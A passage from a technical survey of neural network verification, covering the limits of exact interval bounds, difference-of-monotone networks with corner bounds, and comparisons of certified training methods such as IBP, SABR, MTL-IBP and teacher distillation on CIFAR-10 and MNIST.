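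Wang and colleagues then show that this difficulty extends beyond the construction. For a network that maps the unit cube to $[0,1]$, finding the minimum and maximum to within $\delta$ is NP-hard for any $\delta < \tfrac12$. If $\delta$ is at least $\tfrac12$, answering $\tfrac12$ for both is always correct. To prove hardness, they translate a logical formula into a network whose maximum is above $\tfrac12 + \delta$ if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most $\tfrac12 - \delta$ otherwise. Estimating the maximum to within $\delta$ therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

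If an efficient method could turn any network into one with nearly exact bounds, a single IBP pass through the new network would give the estimate and solve this problem. So no such method exists unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result about finding the network. It does not settle whether training can succeed on particular tasks, or prove that every suitable network must be huge.

Even exact interval bounds are possible in principle for networks that compute with rounded numbers, as they do on actual computers. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that for any target function, rounded to the available numbers, there is a network whose interval bounds match the rounded function's range exactly on every box in $[-1,1]^d$.

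The sliced formula for $|x|$ suggests why the impossibility disappears. Its IBP bounds are exact on every box whose endpoints are multiples of $1/K$, and a computer can represent only finitely many endpoints. But the 32-bit format has about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, so a formula with one slice for each would be too large to be practical.

### The maximum defeats tighter methods too

IBP is the loosest common bounding method, so a tighter method might be exact for more functions. Baader, Müller and colleagues compared the main bounding methods, again requiring exact bounds on every box.

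IBP can handle all monotone piecewise linear functions of one input, but not all convex ones. DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same as CROWN, can handle both groups. So can the triangle relaxation, the tightest method that treats each ReLU separately. It keeps both lower lines of a ReLU, $0$ and $z$, along with the upper line. It was still open whether DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation can handle every such function, including those that are neither monotone nor convex. Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several ReLUs jointly, can handle them all.

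The absolute value function illustrates the gain over IBP. On $[-1,1]$, the upper lines of its two ReLUs are $\tfrac12(x+1)$ and $\tfrac12(1-x)$. The method keeps both lines as functions of $x$, so their slopes cancel and they sum to 1.

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on a very simple function, the maximum. Written as $x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, it has the upper bound

$$x_2 + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 1) = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$$

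on the unit square. This reaches 1.5 at $(1,1)$, where the true maximum is 1.

Rewriting the network does not remove the error. Baader, Müller and colleagues show that any ReLU network for the maximum has a small square on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ where ReLUs switch only on the diagonal itself. On that square, the network simplifies to the formula above without loosening the bounds, so the same error appears at a smaller scale.

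This is surprising because the maximum never falls when an input rises, so two evaluations at opposite corners give its exact range. The relaxation doesn't capture this because it treats each neuron separately, and the neuron $x_1 - x_2$ rises with one input and falls with the other.

The failure concerns networks that compute the maximum exactly. The same-sign network from the previous section comes within 0.05 of the maximum and has exact IBP bounds. Allowing a small approximation error can therefore restore exact bounds, but not for $|x|$.

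### What joint bounds add

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a joint bound for the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Since both inputs are at most 1, the ReLU $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ is at most $1 - x_2$. Adding $x_2$ to both sides gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on the maximum. The triangle relaxation cannot find this inequality because the inequality involves $x_2$ as well as the ReLU's own input.

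They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network that a sufficiently strong multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, and contrast this with the failure of single-neuron methods on the maximum. The contrast is weaker than it looks because their theorem fixes one input set in advance, while the impossibility result for the maximum applies when bounds must be exact on every box. The theorem's proof clips the output to the known exact range, and the same clipping makes IBP exact on one fixed box, as the first repair of $|x|$ showed.

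Joint bounds can still be arbitrarily loose unless the network is rewritten. In one example by Mao, Zhang and Vechev, the first layer can output $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ but not their midpoint $(1,1)$. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 on all reachable points but 0 at the midpoint. Any relaxation that encloses the first layer's outputs in a convex set includes the midpoint, so its lower bound is at most 0. Processing several layers together removes the problem only if the relaxation covers the whole network at once.

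Joint bounds are also slow to compute, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing them only for a small, heuristically chosen set of neurons and using single-neuron bounds for the rest.

### How the cost divides

The table below shows which functions a single-output ReLU network can compute under each restriction. "Approximately" means to any desired accuracy, but not exactly.

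| Function | All weights non-negative | One sign per layer | Any signs, exact IBP bounds | Any signs, nearly exact IBP bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp that levels off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | No | Approximately | Approximately | Yes |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | No | No | No | Yes |

Exact interval bounds already rule out $|x|$ and every other function that changes direction along an axis. Requiring one sign per layer also forces all inputs to move the output in the same direction, which excludes $x_1 - x_2$. The plus and minus labels introduced earlier avoid that loss. Making the weights non-negative in every layer also excludes the ramp and the maximum, without tightening the bounds any further.

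For a classifier, these limits apply to the margin. In the earlier exclusive-or classifier, the margin has the same value at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and is higher everywhere strictly inside the unit square. By the theorem of Mirman and colleagues, no ReLU network can therefore compute that margin with exact IBP bounds. A network with nearly exact bounds can compute it, but the network needs weights of mixed signs, and it needs more neurons as the tolerance shrinks.

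## Can same-sign subnetworks be combined to recover the lost functions?

A single same-sign network cannot compute $x_1 - x_2$ or $|x|$, but one same-sign network minus another can compute both. Fingerhut and colleagues build their networks this way, and two evaluations of each part still give safe bounds. The bounds are no longer exact in general, because subtracting the two intervals brings back some of the looseness that same-sign layers remove. The amount depends on how training splits the function between the two parts.

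### One monotone network minus another

The output of the network is

$$f(x) = \Phi_+(x) - \Phi_-(x),$$

where $\Phi_+$ and $\Phi_-$ are separate subnetworks that both receive the whole input. Their weights are absolute values, as described earlier, so neither subnetwork's output can fall when an input rises. A network with several outputs has a separate pair of subnetworks for each.

Differences of monotone functions cover far more than monotone functions do, because adding a steep enough increasing function makes almost any function monotone. Suppose the slope of $f$ with respect to each input never falls below $-L$. Then $f(x) + L\sum_i x_i$ never falls when an input rises, and

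$$f(x) = \Bigl[f(x) + L\sum_i x_i\Bigr] - L\sum_i x_i$$

is a difference of two monotone functions. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) and *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) use the same linear term for a different purpose. They limit the steepness of an ordinary network and then add the term to make the whole network monotone.

Every ReLU network has bounded slopes, so every function that a ReLU network computes is a difference of two monotone functions. The added function need not be linear. On the whole real line the slope of $x^2$ has no lower limit, but

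$$x^2 = \bigl(\tfrac13x^3 + x^2 + x\bigr) - \bigl(\tfrac13x^3 + x\bigr),$$

and both brackets increase, since their slopes are $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+1$. Tahir (2023), in *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions*, proves that every polynomial of one input has such a split into two increasing polynomials.

The subnetworks must also be able to compute the two monotone functions. With only ReLUs, for example, no difference of two non-negative networks computes the maximum of two inputs exactly. Bakaev and colleagues note that a kink in a non-negative ReLU network never runs in a direction where both inputs increase together. The maximum has its kink along $x_1 = x_2$, where both inputs increase together, and subtracting one network from another creates no new kinks.

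Such a difference can still approximate any continuous function on a box arbitrarily closely, by the earlier argument about classifier margins.

### Bounds from two opposite corners

The bounds come from the theory of mixed-monotone functions. A function $f$ is mixed-monotone if there is a function $d$ of two arguments, called a decomposition function, such that

- $d(x, x) = f(x)$ for every $x$,
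- $d$ never falls when its first argument rises,
- $d$ never rises when its second argument rises.

Let $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ be the lower and upper corners of a box. For any $x$ in the box, changing one argument at a time gives

$$d(\underline{x}, \overline{x}) \le d(x, \overline{x}) \le d(x,x) = f(x) \le d(\overline{x}, x) \le d(\overline{x}, \underline{x}).$$

The two outer values bound $f$ on the whole box. For the difference network, $d(x,y) = \Phi_+(x) - \Phi_-(y)$ is a decomposition function, so the output lies in

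$$\bigl[\,\Phi_+(\underline{x}) - \Phi_-(\overline{x}),\;\; \Phi_+(\overline{x}) - \Phi_-(\underline{x})\,\bigr].$$

The width of this interval is the rise of $\Phi_+$ across the box plus the rise of $\Phi_-$. The range of each subnetwork is exact, but the lower bound combines the lowest value of $\Phi_+$ with the highest value of $\Phi_-$, which occur at opposite corners of the box. The margin of a same-sign classifier has the same problem because it is also a difference of monotone functions.

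Adding a steep function $Lx$ to both parts makes the split possible. The two copies cancel in the output, but they widen the interval bound by $2Lw$ on a box of width $w$.

Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with the function from the earlier skip-connection example, $f(x) = 1 - |x-1|$ on $[0,2]$. That example amounts to the split

$$\Phi_+(x) = x, \qquad \Phi_-(x) = 2\max(0,\, x-1).$$

Its bounds of $[-2, 2]$ are four times as wide as the exact range, partly because both parts rise together between 1 and 2. Subtracting $\max(0, x-1)$ from each leaves

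$$\Phi_+(x) = \min(x, 1), \qquad \Phi_-(x) = \max(0,\, x-1).$$

The function is the same, but each part now rises by 1 instead of 2, and the bounds shrink to $[-1,1]$. One part contains all the rises and the other all the falls. *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width* (2024) splits every piecewise linear function of one input in almost the same way, adding a small slope to keep both parts strictly monotone.

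### The limit on any such split

No split of $1 - |x-1|$ gives a narrower interval than 2. Proposition 3 of Fingerhut and colleagues states the general limit in terms of chains. A chain is a sequence of points in the box, $x_0 \le x_1 \le \dots \le x_p$, in which each point is at least as high as the previous one in every coordinate. The total variation of $f$ is the largest value that

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{p} |f(x_\ell) - f(x_{\ell-1})|$$

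can approach over all chains. For one input, it is simply the sum of all rises and falls. The proposition states that the interval is never narrower than the total variation, and that some pair of monotone functions reaches this limit.

In one step of a chain, $f$ changes by the rise of $\Phi_+$ minus the rise of $\Phi_-$, so the size of the change is at most the sum of the two rises. Over the whole chain, the sizes of these changes add up to at most the total rise of both parts across the box, which is the width of the interval.

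To reach the limit, let $v(x)$ be the total variation of $f$ between the lower corner and $x$, and choose

$$\Phi_+ = \tfrac12(v + f), \qquad \Phi_- = \tfrac12(v - f).$$

Both parts are nondecreasing because $v$ grows by at least as much as $f$ changes. Their sum is $v$, so together they rise by exactly the total variation. With one input, the same split is also optimal on every smaller box. With several inputs, the proposition only guarantees an optimal split for one box at a time, but a trained network has to use the same split on every box.

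Yang, Mickelin and Ozay (2018), in *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity*, apply two standard constructions to $x^2$ on $[-1,1]$, and both results are far from the limit.

| Split of $x^2$ | Bounds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Add a linear function to both parts | $[-3, 5]$ | 8 |
| Use $v$ as the increasing part | $[-1, 3]$ | 4 |
| Use $\tfrac12(v+f)$ and $\tfrac12(v-f)$ | $[0, 2]$ | 2 |
| Exact range | $[0, 1]$ | 1 |

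For some functions, the limit does not loosen the bounds. On the unit square, $x_1 - x_2$ has a total variation of 2 and a range of $[-1,1]$, so splitting it into $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives exact bounds. For $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$, the total variation is 2 but the range has width 1, so the best interval is twice as wide as the range, which is no better than plain IBP on the two-ReLU formula for $|x|$.

The sliced network for $|x|$ in the previous section gets much closer because it combines the rising and falling parts and then applies ReLUs, which cap the error. In the difference network, nothing follows the subtraction. The factor of 2 therefore comes from subtracting at the end and doesn't apply to neural networks in general.

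The limit also does not apply to every decomposition function. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) describes one that gives the exact range of any continuous function. However, it is defined as the minimum or maximum of $f$ over the box, so evaluating it means solving the original problem, which Tahir notes is generally inefficient. Fingerhut and colleagues leave other decomposition functions to future work.

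### Training the split

Training can look for a good split because the interval's width is a simple formula in the weights. For an input $x$ with target $t$, the loss is

$$\|f(x) - t\|^2 + \beta \cdot \text{width of the bounds on } [x - \epsilon,\; x + \epsilon],$$

where the width is summed over all outputs. The penalty can shrink the interval by removing rises that the two parts share, which leaves the function unchanged, or by flattening the function itself. Each step takes only one evaluation for the prediction error and two for the bounds. The weight $\beta$ starts at zero and increases in stages, so that the network fits the data before the penalty tightens the interval.

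Fingerhut and colleagues varied $\beta$ for three-layer networks on two tasks: learning the curve $\sin x + 0.3\sin 3x + 0.05x$ between $-3$ and $3$, and predicting the next fill levels of two connected tanks. They measured accuracy by $R^2$ and looseness by the enclosure ratio, the width of the bounds divided by the width of the exact range. This ratio is the reciprocal of tightness, so 1 is best and larger values are worse. They estimated the exact range by sampling, which can make the ratios slightly too high.

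| $\beta$ | Curve: $R^2$ | Curve: enclosure ratio | Tanks: $R^2$ | Tanks: enclosure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.985 | 1.82 | 1.000 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 1.02 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 1.004 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 1.00 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.939 | 1.00 | 0.865 | 1.00 |

A small penalty removed nearly all the excess interval width while barely reducing accuracy, so most of that width must have come from shared rises. Almost none remained at $\beta = 0.05$, so stronger penalties could narrow the interval only by flattening the function, which lowered accuracy.

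The ratio depends on the size of the boxes, so it can be near 1 here even though it is 2 for $|x|$. Over the whole interval from $-3$ to $3$, the curve has a total variation of about 4.05 and a range of width 2.07, so even the best split would give bounds nearly twice as wide as the exact range. On a small box the curve usually only rises or only falls, and then the best split gives the exact range. With a radius of 0.05 and evenly spread centres, only about one box in ten contains a turning point.

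The tank task is even easier because a single monotone network could learn it. For a constant inflow, higher current levels always lead to higher levels at the next step. The change in the levels need not be monotone, and when Fingerhut and colleagues trained eight-layer networks to predict that change instead, the enclosure ratio was 1.37 rather than 1.08.

The linear term of *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* performs much worse than sign constraints in this architecture. Fingerhut and colleagues also built $\Phi_+$ and $\Phi_-$ from such networks, each with its own steep linear term, and tested them on a function of two inputs with a radius of 0.5. The enclosure ratio was 19.4, compared with 1.045 for sign-constrained subnetworks. On the one-input curve, the $R^2$ of the networks with linear terms dropped to 0.75 at eight layers, while the sign-constrained version reached 0.996.

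### How much accuracy does the architecture cost?

Without the width penalty, the difference networks' mean $R^2$ was within 0.011 of the mean for unconstrained networks of about the same size, on the curve, the tanks and a simulated pendulum. Fingerhut and colleagues conclude that the constraint doesn't prevent effective training.

That is fair, but when $R^2$ is near 1, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in unexplained variance. With four layers on the curve, the unconstrained network scored 0.9998 and the difference network 0.9895, so the unexplained variance rose from 0.02% to about 1%, roughly fifty times as much. It about doubled on the pendulum and hardly changed with eight layers on the tanks.

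### Tightness and speed on the same networks

The table gives the cleanest comparison of the bounding methods because it tests all of them on the same difference networks, trained on the curve without the width penalty. It shows the mean enclosure ratio over five training runs for boxes of radius 0.05.

| Layers | Two corners, or IBP | Zonotopes | CROWN | alpha-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
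| 3 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

Zonotopes and CROWN add some error at every nonlinear layer, so their bounds loosen with depth. The corner bounds lose precision only at the final subtraction. They are the loosest at two layers but tighter than zonotopes and CROWN at eight. Alpha-CROWN, which optimises its bounding lines for each box, is almost exact at every depth.

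Fingerhut and colleagues do not explain the poor result at two layers. A likely cause is that a shallow subnetwork has few ways to make its output level off after rising, so $\Phi_+$ keeps rising where the curve falls, and $\Phi_-$ has to rise even faster to compensate. The width penalty might correct this, but they did not test it at two layers.

IBP gives the same interval as evaluating the two corners, because it computes the exact range of each same-sign subnetwork and then subtracts the intervals. The architecture therefore needs no new verifier, and the advantage of corner evaluations over IBP is speed. At eight layers, the corner evaluations took 0.21 milliseconds per box, compared with 2.35 for IBP, 54 for CROWN and 4,330 for alpha-CROWN in the same software library. In a different toolbox, they were 32 times as fast as zonotopes.

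Some of these gains may come from the library's overhead, since IBP on a non-negative network needs little more arithmetic than two evaluations. Fingerhut and colleagues did not separate that overhead from the time spent computing the bounds. With IBP as the baseline instead, CROWN took 23 times as long and alpha-CROWN about 1,840 times as long.

### Comparisons with unconstrained networks

In other experiments, Fingerhut and colleagues compared corner bounds on difference networks with zonotopes on unconstrained networks. These comparisons changed both the architecture and the bounding method, so they don't separate the two effects.

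On the curve, again without the width penalty, two-layer difference networks had an enclosure ratio of 5.92, against 1.08 for zonotopes on the unconstrained networks. At eight layers, the difference networks had the lower ratio, at 1.19 against 1.38. The corner bounds compare better with zonotopes on larger boxes. They became tighter than zonotopes at a median radius of 1 with three layers and 0.04 with eight. The ratio of 5.92 differs from the 3.58 in the table above because the two experiments used separately trained networks.

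With 20 inputs, the ratio was 1.07 for the difference networks and 1.77 for zonotopes. On a function of 100 inputs, only two of which enter nonlinearly, the ratios were 1.17 and 360. But at least one of the unconstrained networks behind the 360 had an $R^2$ below 0.9, even though the appendix states that the comparisons leave out such cases. The largest number of inputs without this problem is 20.

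They also applied the tank networks repeatedly, using each step's bounds as the next step's input. With eight layers, the median zonotope interval for the unconstrained networks exceeded $10^6$ after eleven steps, although the true set of states was shrinking. Storing more detailed zonotopes made the intervals smaller but did not delay the divergence. The corner bounds stayed close to the sampled states. This test favours the corner bounds because a monotone map sends the corners of one box to the corners of the next, which avoids the wrapping effect. They did not run the test on the difference networks for the pendulum, whose motion does not preserve order.

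All the experiments are regression tasks with 32 neurons per hidden layer in each subnetwork. The method should extend to classifiers, because the difference between two class scores computed this way is still one monotone function minus another, but Fingerhut and colleagues did not test any. The bounds cover only the network's predictions, so a safety proof for the real tanks would also have to account for the prediction error.

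Fingerhut and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had used enforced monotonicity for formal verification before. They do not cite Lin and colleagues, who penalise negative weights to push networks towards monotonicity for the same purpose.

### Decomposing a network after training

Mixed monotonicity can also bound a network already trained without sign constraints. Meyer first bounds the network's slopes by multiplying intervals for the weights and activation slopes of successive layers, then applies the corner rule described earlier.

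Analyzing the whole network as one function keeps track of the original inputs but gives wide slope bounds, while going layer by layer gives narrow slope bounds but, like IBP, loses track of how neurons depend on each other. Meyer cannot tell in advance which is better, so the algorithm bounds every run of consecutive layers, $L(L+1)/2$ runs for a network with $L$ layers, and intersects the results.

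Meyer tested this on three digit classifiers with 256 neurons per hidden layer, using 250 images and a radius of 0.03.

| Hidden layers | Images with bounds at least as tight as CROWN's | Time per image | CROWN's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.4% | 15 s | 0.78 s |
| 4 | 54% | 36 s | 4.1 s |
| 6 | 15.6% | 69 s | 10 s |

The bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than those of IBP, which took about 0.02 seconds. Their advantage over CROWN shrank with depth, whereas the difference networks' corner bounds improved relative to CROWN. A difference network needs no slope bounds because its weights guarantee which part rises and which part falls.

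The method works with almost any activation function, including ones that both rise and fall, and the network needs no retraining. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) extends it to networks whose weights are uncertain. On these networks, it gives tighter bounds in less time than a method based on symbolic intervals, though the symbolic method often performs better when only the inputs vary.

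*Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (2021) applies mixed monotonicity to networks whose output is the solution of an equation instead of the result of a fixed sequence of layers. It bounds the original network using a second one with twice as many inputs and outputs, much like the doubling for control loops. On a pre-trained network, this method certified more robustness than IBP or a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

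## How does the constraint compare with other ways of training for verification?

The most common way to train a verifiable network is to include the interval bounds in the loss without constraining the signs of the weights. Training can then narrow the bounds in whatever way reduces accuracy the least. It may remove paths that cancel, shrink the weights or switch neurons off.

### Interval bounds in the loss

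For every training image, Gowal and colleagues compute the worst scores that IBP allows: the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. If $z$ stands for the ordinary scores, $\hat z(\epsilon)$ for the worst ones, $y$ for the correct class and $\ell$ for cross-entropy, the loss is

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y).$$

The IBP term that Lin and colleagues tried alongside their sign penalty measures only the width of the output intervals. In the usual IBP training loss, by contrast, a wide interval adds little if the correct class's lowest possible score is still well above the highest possible scores of the other classes.

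Training starts as ordinary training, with $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, then gradually lowers $\kappa$, typically to $\tfrac12$, and widens the box. Gowal and colleagues found that the widening had to be gradual and that a final box larger than the one used for testing often gave better results. On a small digit network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with this method, 1.5 with ordinary training, and 8.5 with adversarial training, which trains on images altered by an attack such as PGD.

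The networks adapt to the bounds during training. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$, IBP alone certified 31.6% of the test images, and an exact solver with ten minutes per image certified 32.0%. The gap was larger at $\epsilon = 2/255$, where IBP certified 44.1% and the solver certified 50.0%.

### Why does the gradient favour tight bounds?

If the weights of two linear layers change but the function they compute together does not, the exact radius stays fixed, so training can narrow the IBP bounds only by removing cancellation between paths.

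Tightness can also rise when the function changes. In the earlier example with a single input, the hidden neurons compute $x$ and $3x$, and the output weights are $(5, -3)$. The paths have values $5$ and $-9$, so tightness is $4/14$, or 0.29. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the IBP radius changes the first-layer weights to $0.5$ and $2.7$ and the output weights to $4.9$ and $-2.7$. The paths now have values $2.45$ and $-7.29$, and tightness is 0.50. The smaller path shrank by about half because it has one large weight and one small one, and the gradient on the small weight is large.

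The step would leave tightness unchanged if the two weights on each path had equal magnitude, because it would shrink both paths by the same factor.

Mao and colleagues give a general condition in their Theorem 3.9, for linear networks. Let $E_{ij}$ be the exact radius of output $i$ per unit of radius in input $j$, and $B_{ij}$ the corresponding IBP radius. The theorem assumes that $E_{ij}/B_{ij}$ is the same for every pair and, in the form that the proof uses, that

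$$\frac{\|\nabla E_{ij}\|}{E_{ij}} \;\le\; \frac12\,\frac{\|\nabla B_{ij}\|}{B_{ij}},$$

where the gradients are with respect to all the weights. In words, the IBP radius must be at least twice as sensitive to the weights as the exact radius, in percentage terms. A small gradient step on the extra loss that IBP adds to ordinary training then never lowers tightness, because the exact radius cannot shrink by as large a percentage as the IBP radius.

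The second assumption is very restrictive. In a two-layer linear network, the derivatives of the two radii with respect to a weight both have the magnitude of the other weight on the path, so the two gradients have equal length. Since $E_{ij}$ is never larger than $B_{ij}$, the left side is at least twice the right side, and the theorem never applies. It can apply to deeper networks, but the measurements below are better evidence that IBP training raises tightness.

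Rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can lower the sign penalty without changing the function. It can't lower the IBP loss this way, because the output's IBP bounds depend on products of weights, which stay the same. The IBP loss also doesn't prescribe a sign for any layer, so training can settle on any plus and minus labelling that gives exact bounds.

### How tight does a trained network need to be?

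Mao and colleagues measured tightness on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network under five training methods. Besides adversarial training with PGD and plain IBP training, they included three methods that lie between the two:

- COLT attacks the network from inside, searching a bounded region of a hidden layer instead of the image.
- IBP-R adds a lightly weighted penalty to adversarial training. The penalty measures the area of the relaxed ReLUs, which depends on their IBP bounds.
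- SABR uses an attack to find a damaging image, then applies IBP to a small box around it. This box covers only part of the allowed changes, so the bounds prove nothing during training, and a verifier has to check the full box afterwards.

| Training | Accuracy, $2/255$ | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, $8/255$ | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
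| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

At both radii, the methods with tighter bounds have lower ordinary accuracy. At $2/255$, IBP-R has the highest certified accuracy even though its IBP bounds are about 30 times too wide. IBP training makes the bounds nearly exact but certifies 10.7 percentage points fewer images. At $8/255$, by contrast, the two methods with tightness above 0.9 certify the most. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences between rows mean little.

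Tightness also measures how far the signs agree. At a tightness of $\tau$, paths with the minority sign make up $(1-\tau)/2$ of the total path size, counting only paths through active neurons. That share is about 1% for IBP training at $8/255$. It is 41% for SABR at $2/255$ and 48% for IBP-R, close to the 50% expected from random signs. IBP training at large radii therefore comes close to the path condition for exact bounds without any explicit rule about signs.

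A more controlled experiment varied only the size of SABR's box, on a seven-layer convolutional network with a perturbation radius of $2/255$. As the box shrank, tightness fell, but both ordinary and certified accuracy rose. Certified accuracy kept improving until the box had about 40% of the full radius, when tightness was below 0.5.

Width has a similar effect. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train fully connected networks with six hidden layers to classify digits, the same general type of network as Lin and colleagues used. Increasing the width from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.1$ from 67.7% to 79.9% and lowered tightness from 0.87 to 0.80.

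Loose IBP bounds do less harm in these tests because the final verifier uses branch and bound with tighter relaxations. It can recover much of the tightness lost with IBP if it doesn't have to split the network into too many cases. Full tightness therefore also seems to be the wrong goal for a sign constraint when perturbations are small.

The same-sign constraint may reduce accuracy by a different amount, though. IBP training reduces the absolute width of the bounds, which also limits how far the outputs can actually move, whereas matching signs doesn't necessarily reduce that width. We therefore can't infer from the table what accuracy a same-sign network with a tightness of 0.8 would achieve.

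### Stable neurons

Other methods try to reduce the verifier's work directly. Besides the $\ell_1$ regularisation described earlier, Xiao and colleagues proposed a ReLU stability loss to leave fewer unstable ReLUs for a mixed-integer solver. It encourages each neuron's lower and upper bounds to have the same sign.

IBP training soon achieved higher certified accuracy than the method of Xiao and colleagues. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, Gowal and colleagues used IBP to certify 92.0% of the test images, compared with 80.7% for Xiao and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, IBP certified 32.0%, compared with 20.3%. The network architectures differed, so the training loss may not explain the whole gap.

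In 2025, *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* proposed a penalty that can be computed without bounds. During training, an attack searches the box for an input that makes the neurons behave as differently as possible from how they behave on the original image, and the loss penalises the difference. For hidden layers, the loss uses the cosine similarity between the two lists of values before the ReLU, with more weight on layers that have fewer neurons. For the output, it compares the predicted class probabilities.

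Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute for counting neurons that switch. The lists $(10,\, 0.1)$ and $(10,\, -0.1)$ have a similarity of 0.9998, even though the second neuron has switched off. Training needs a substitute because the count changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

The tests used alpha-beta-CROWN on 1,000 MNIST images, with two minutes per image. For the largest digit network, which had 1.9 million parameters, the verifier proved 46.3% of the images robust at $\epsilon = 0.2$ when the network was trained with the same-sign constraint. It proved at most 2.3% robust when the network was trained with the ReLU stability loss or either of two kinds of adversarial training. The constrained network's ordinary accuracy was 99.0%, about the same as with the other methods. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the verifier proved none of the images robust for the constrained network, although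 more than half of its neurons were stable.

These comparisons leave out IBP training, which does much better at large radii. The best of the three digit classifiers trained for consistency reached 60.1% at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues reached 91.8% with interval bounds alone, so a longer time limit doesn't explain the difference. Its ordinary accuracy was 98.3%, compared with 98.8% for the classifier trained for consistency.

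Same-sign training can remove only the splits that loose interval bounds cause. A consistency penalty changes what a neuron computes, so it can also stabilise a neuron that would otherwise switch between active and inactive within the input box.

### Small output sets

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) trains on the whole set of possible outputs. It encloses the set in a zonotope and assigns a separate gradient to each point inside. The gradients are chosen to move the set towards the correct answer and to shrink it by pulling its points towards the centre. Most other methods use a single gradient, usually the one at the worst point.

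The intended verifier propagates zonotopes through the network once, without splitting the problem, so its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Koller and colleagues report that their training method performs competitively with other robust training methods on networks that such fast algorithms can verify.

Sign constraints help this zonotope verifier less than they help IBP, because zonotopes already account for cancellation between paths through linear layers. The loss also penalises how much the outputs actually change, which a same-sign constraint does not limit.

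### The best results in 2026

The leading methods for ReLU networks combine attacks with IBP. One of the simplest is MTL-IBP, whose loss is a weighted average of the loss on attacked images and the IBP loss. Two other methods add a teacher, a network that has already been adversarially trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains the new network to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original.

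The teachers are accurate but almost impossible to verify. The AD-CERT teacher for $2/255$ classified 88.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Melis and colleagues list the following results for CIFAR-10, some of which come from earlier publications.

| Method | Accuracy, $2/255$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, $8/255$ | Certified accuracy |
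|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

The differences among the top ReLU methods are too small to rank them reliably. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own software, with the settings they had used for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy at $2/255$ was 59.8% instead of 64.6%. That drop is about ten times the gap between the two methods in the table. De Palma repeated each run six times and found stronger evidence that a teacher helps. At $2/255$, the teacher raised average certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. At $8/255$, it raised ordinary accuracy but had no clear effect on certified accuracy.

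Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four IBP-based methods the same tuning budget and compared them across many trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At radius $2/255$, SABR and MTL-IBP clearly did best. At $8/255$, the methods performed about equally, and plain IBP was among the best when ordinary accuracy had priority. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test images inflates published results.

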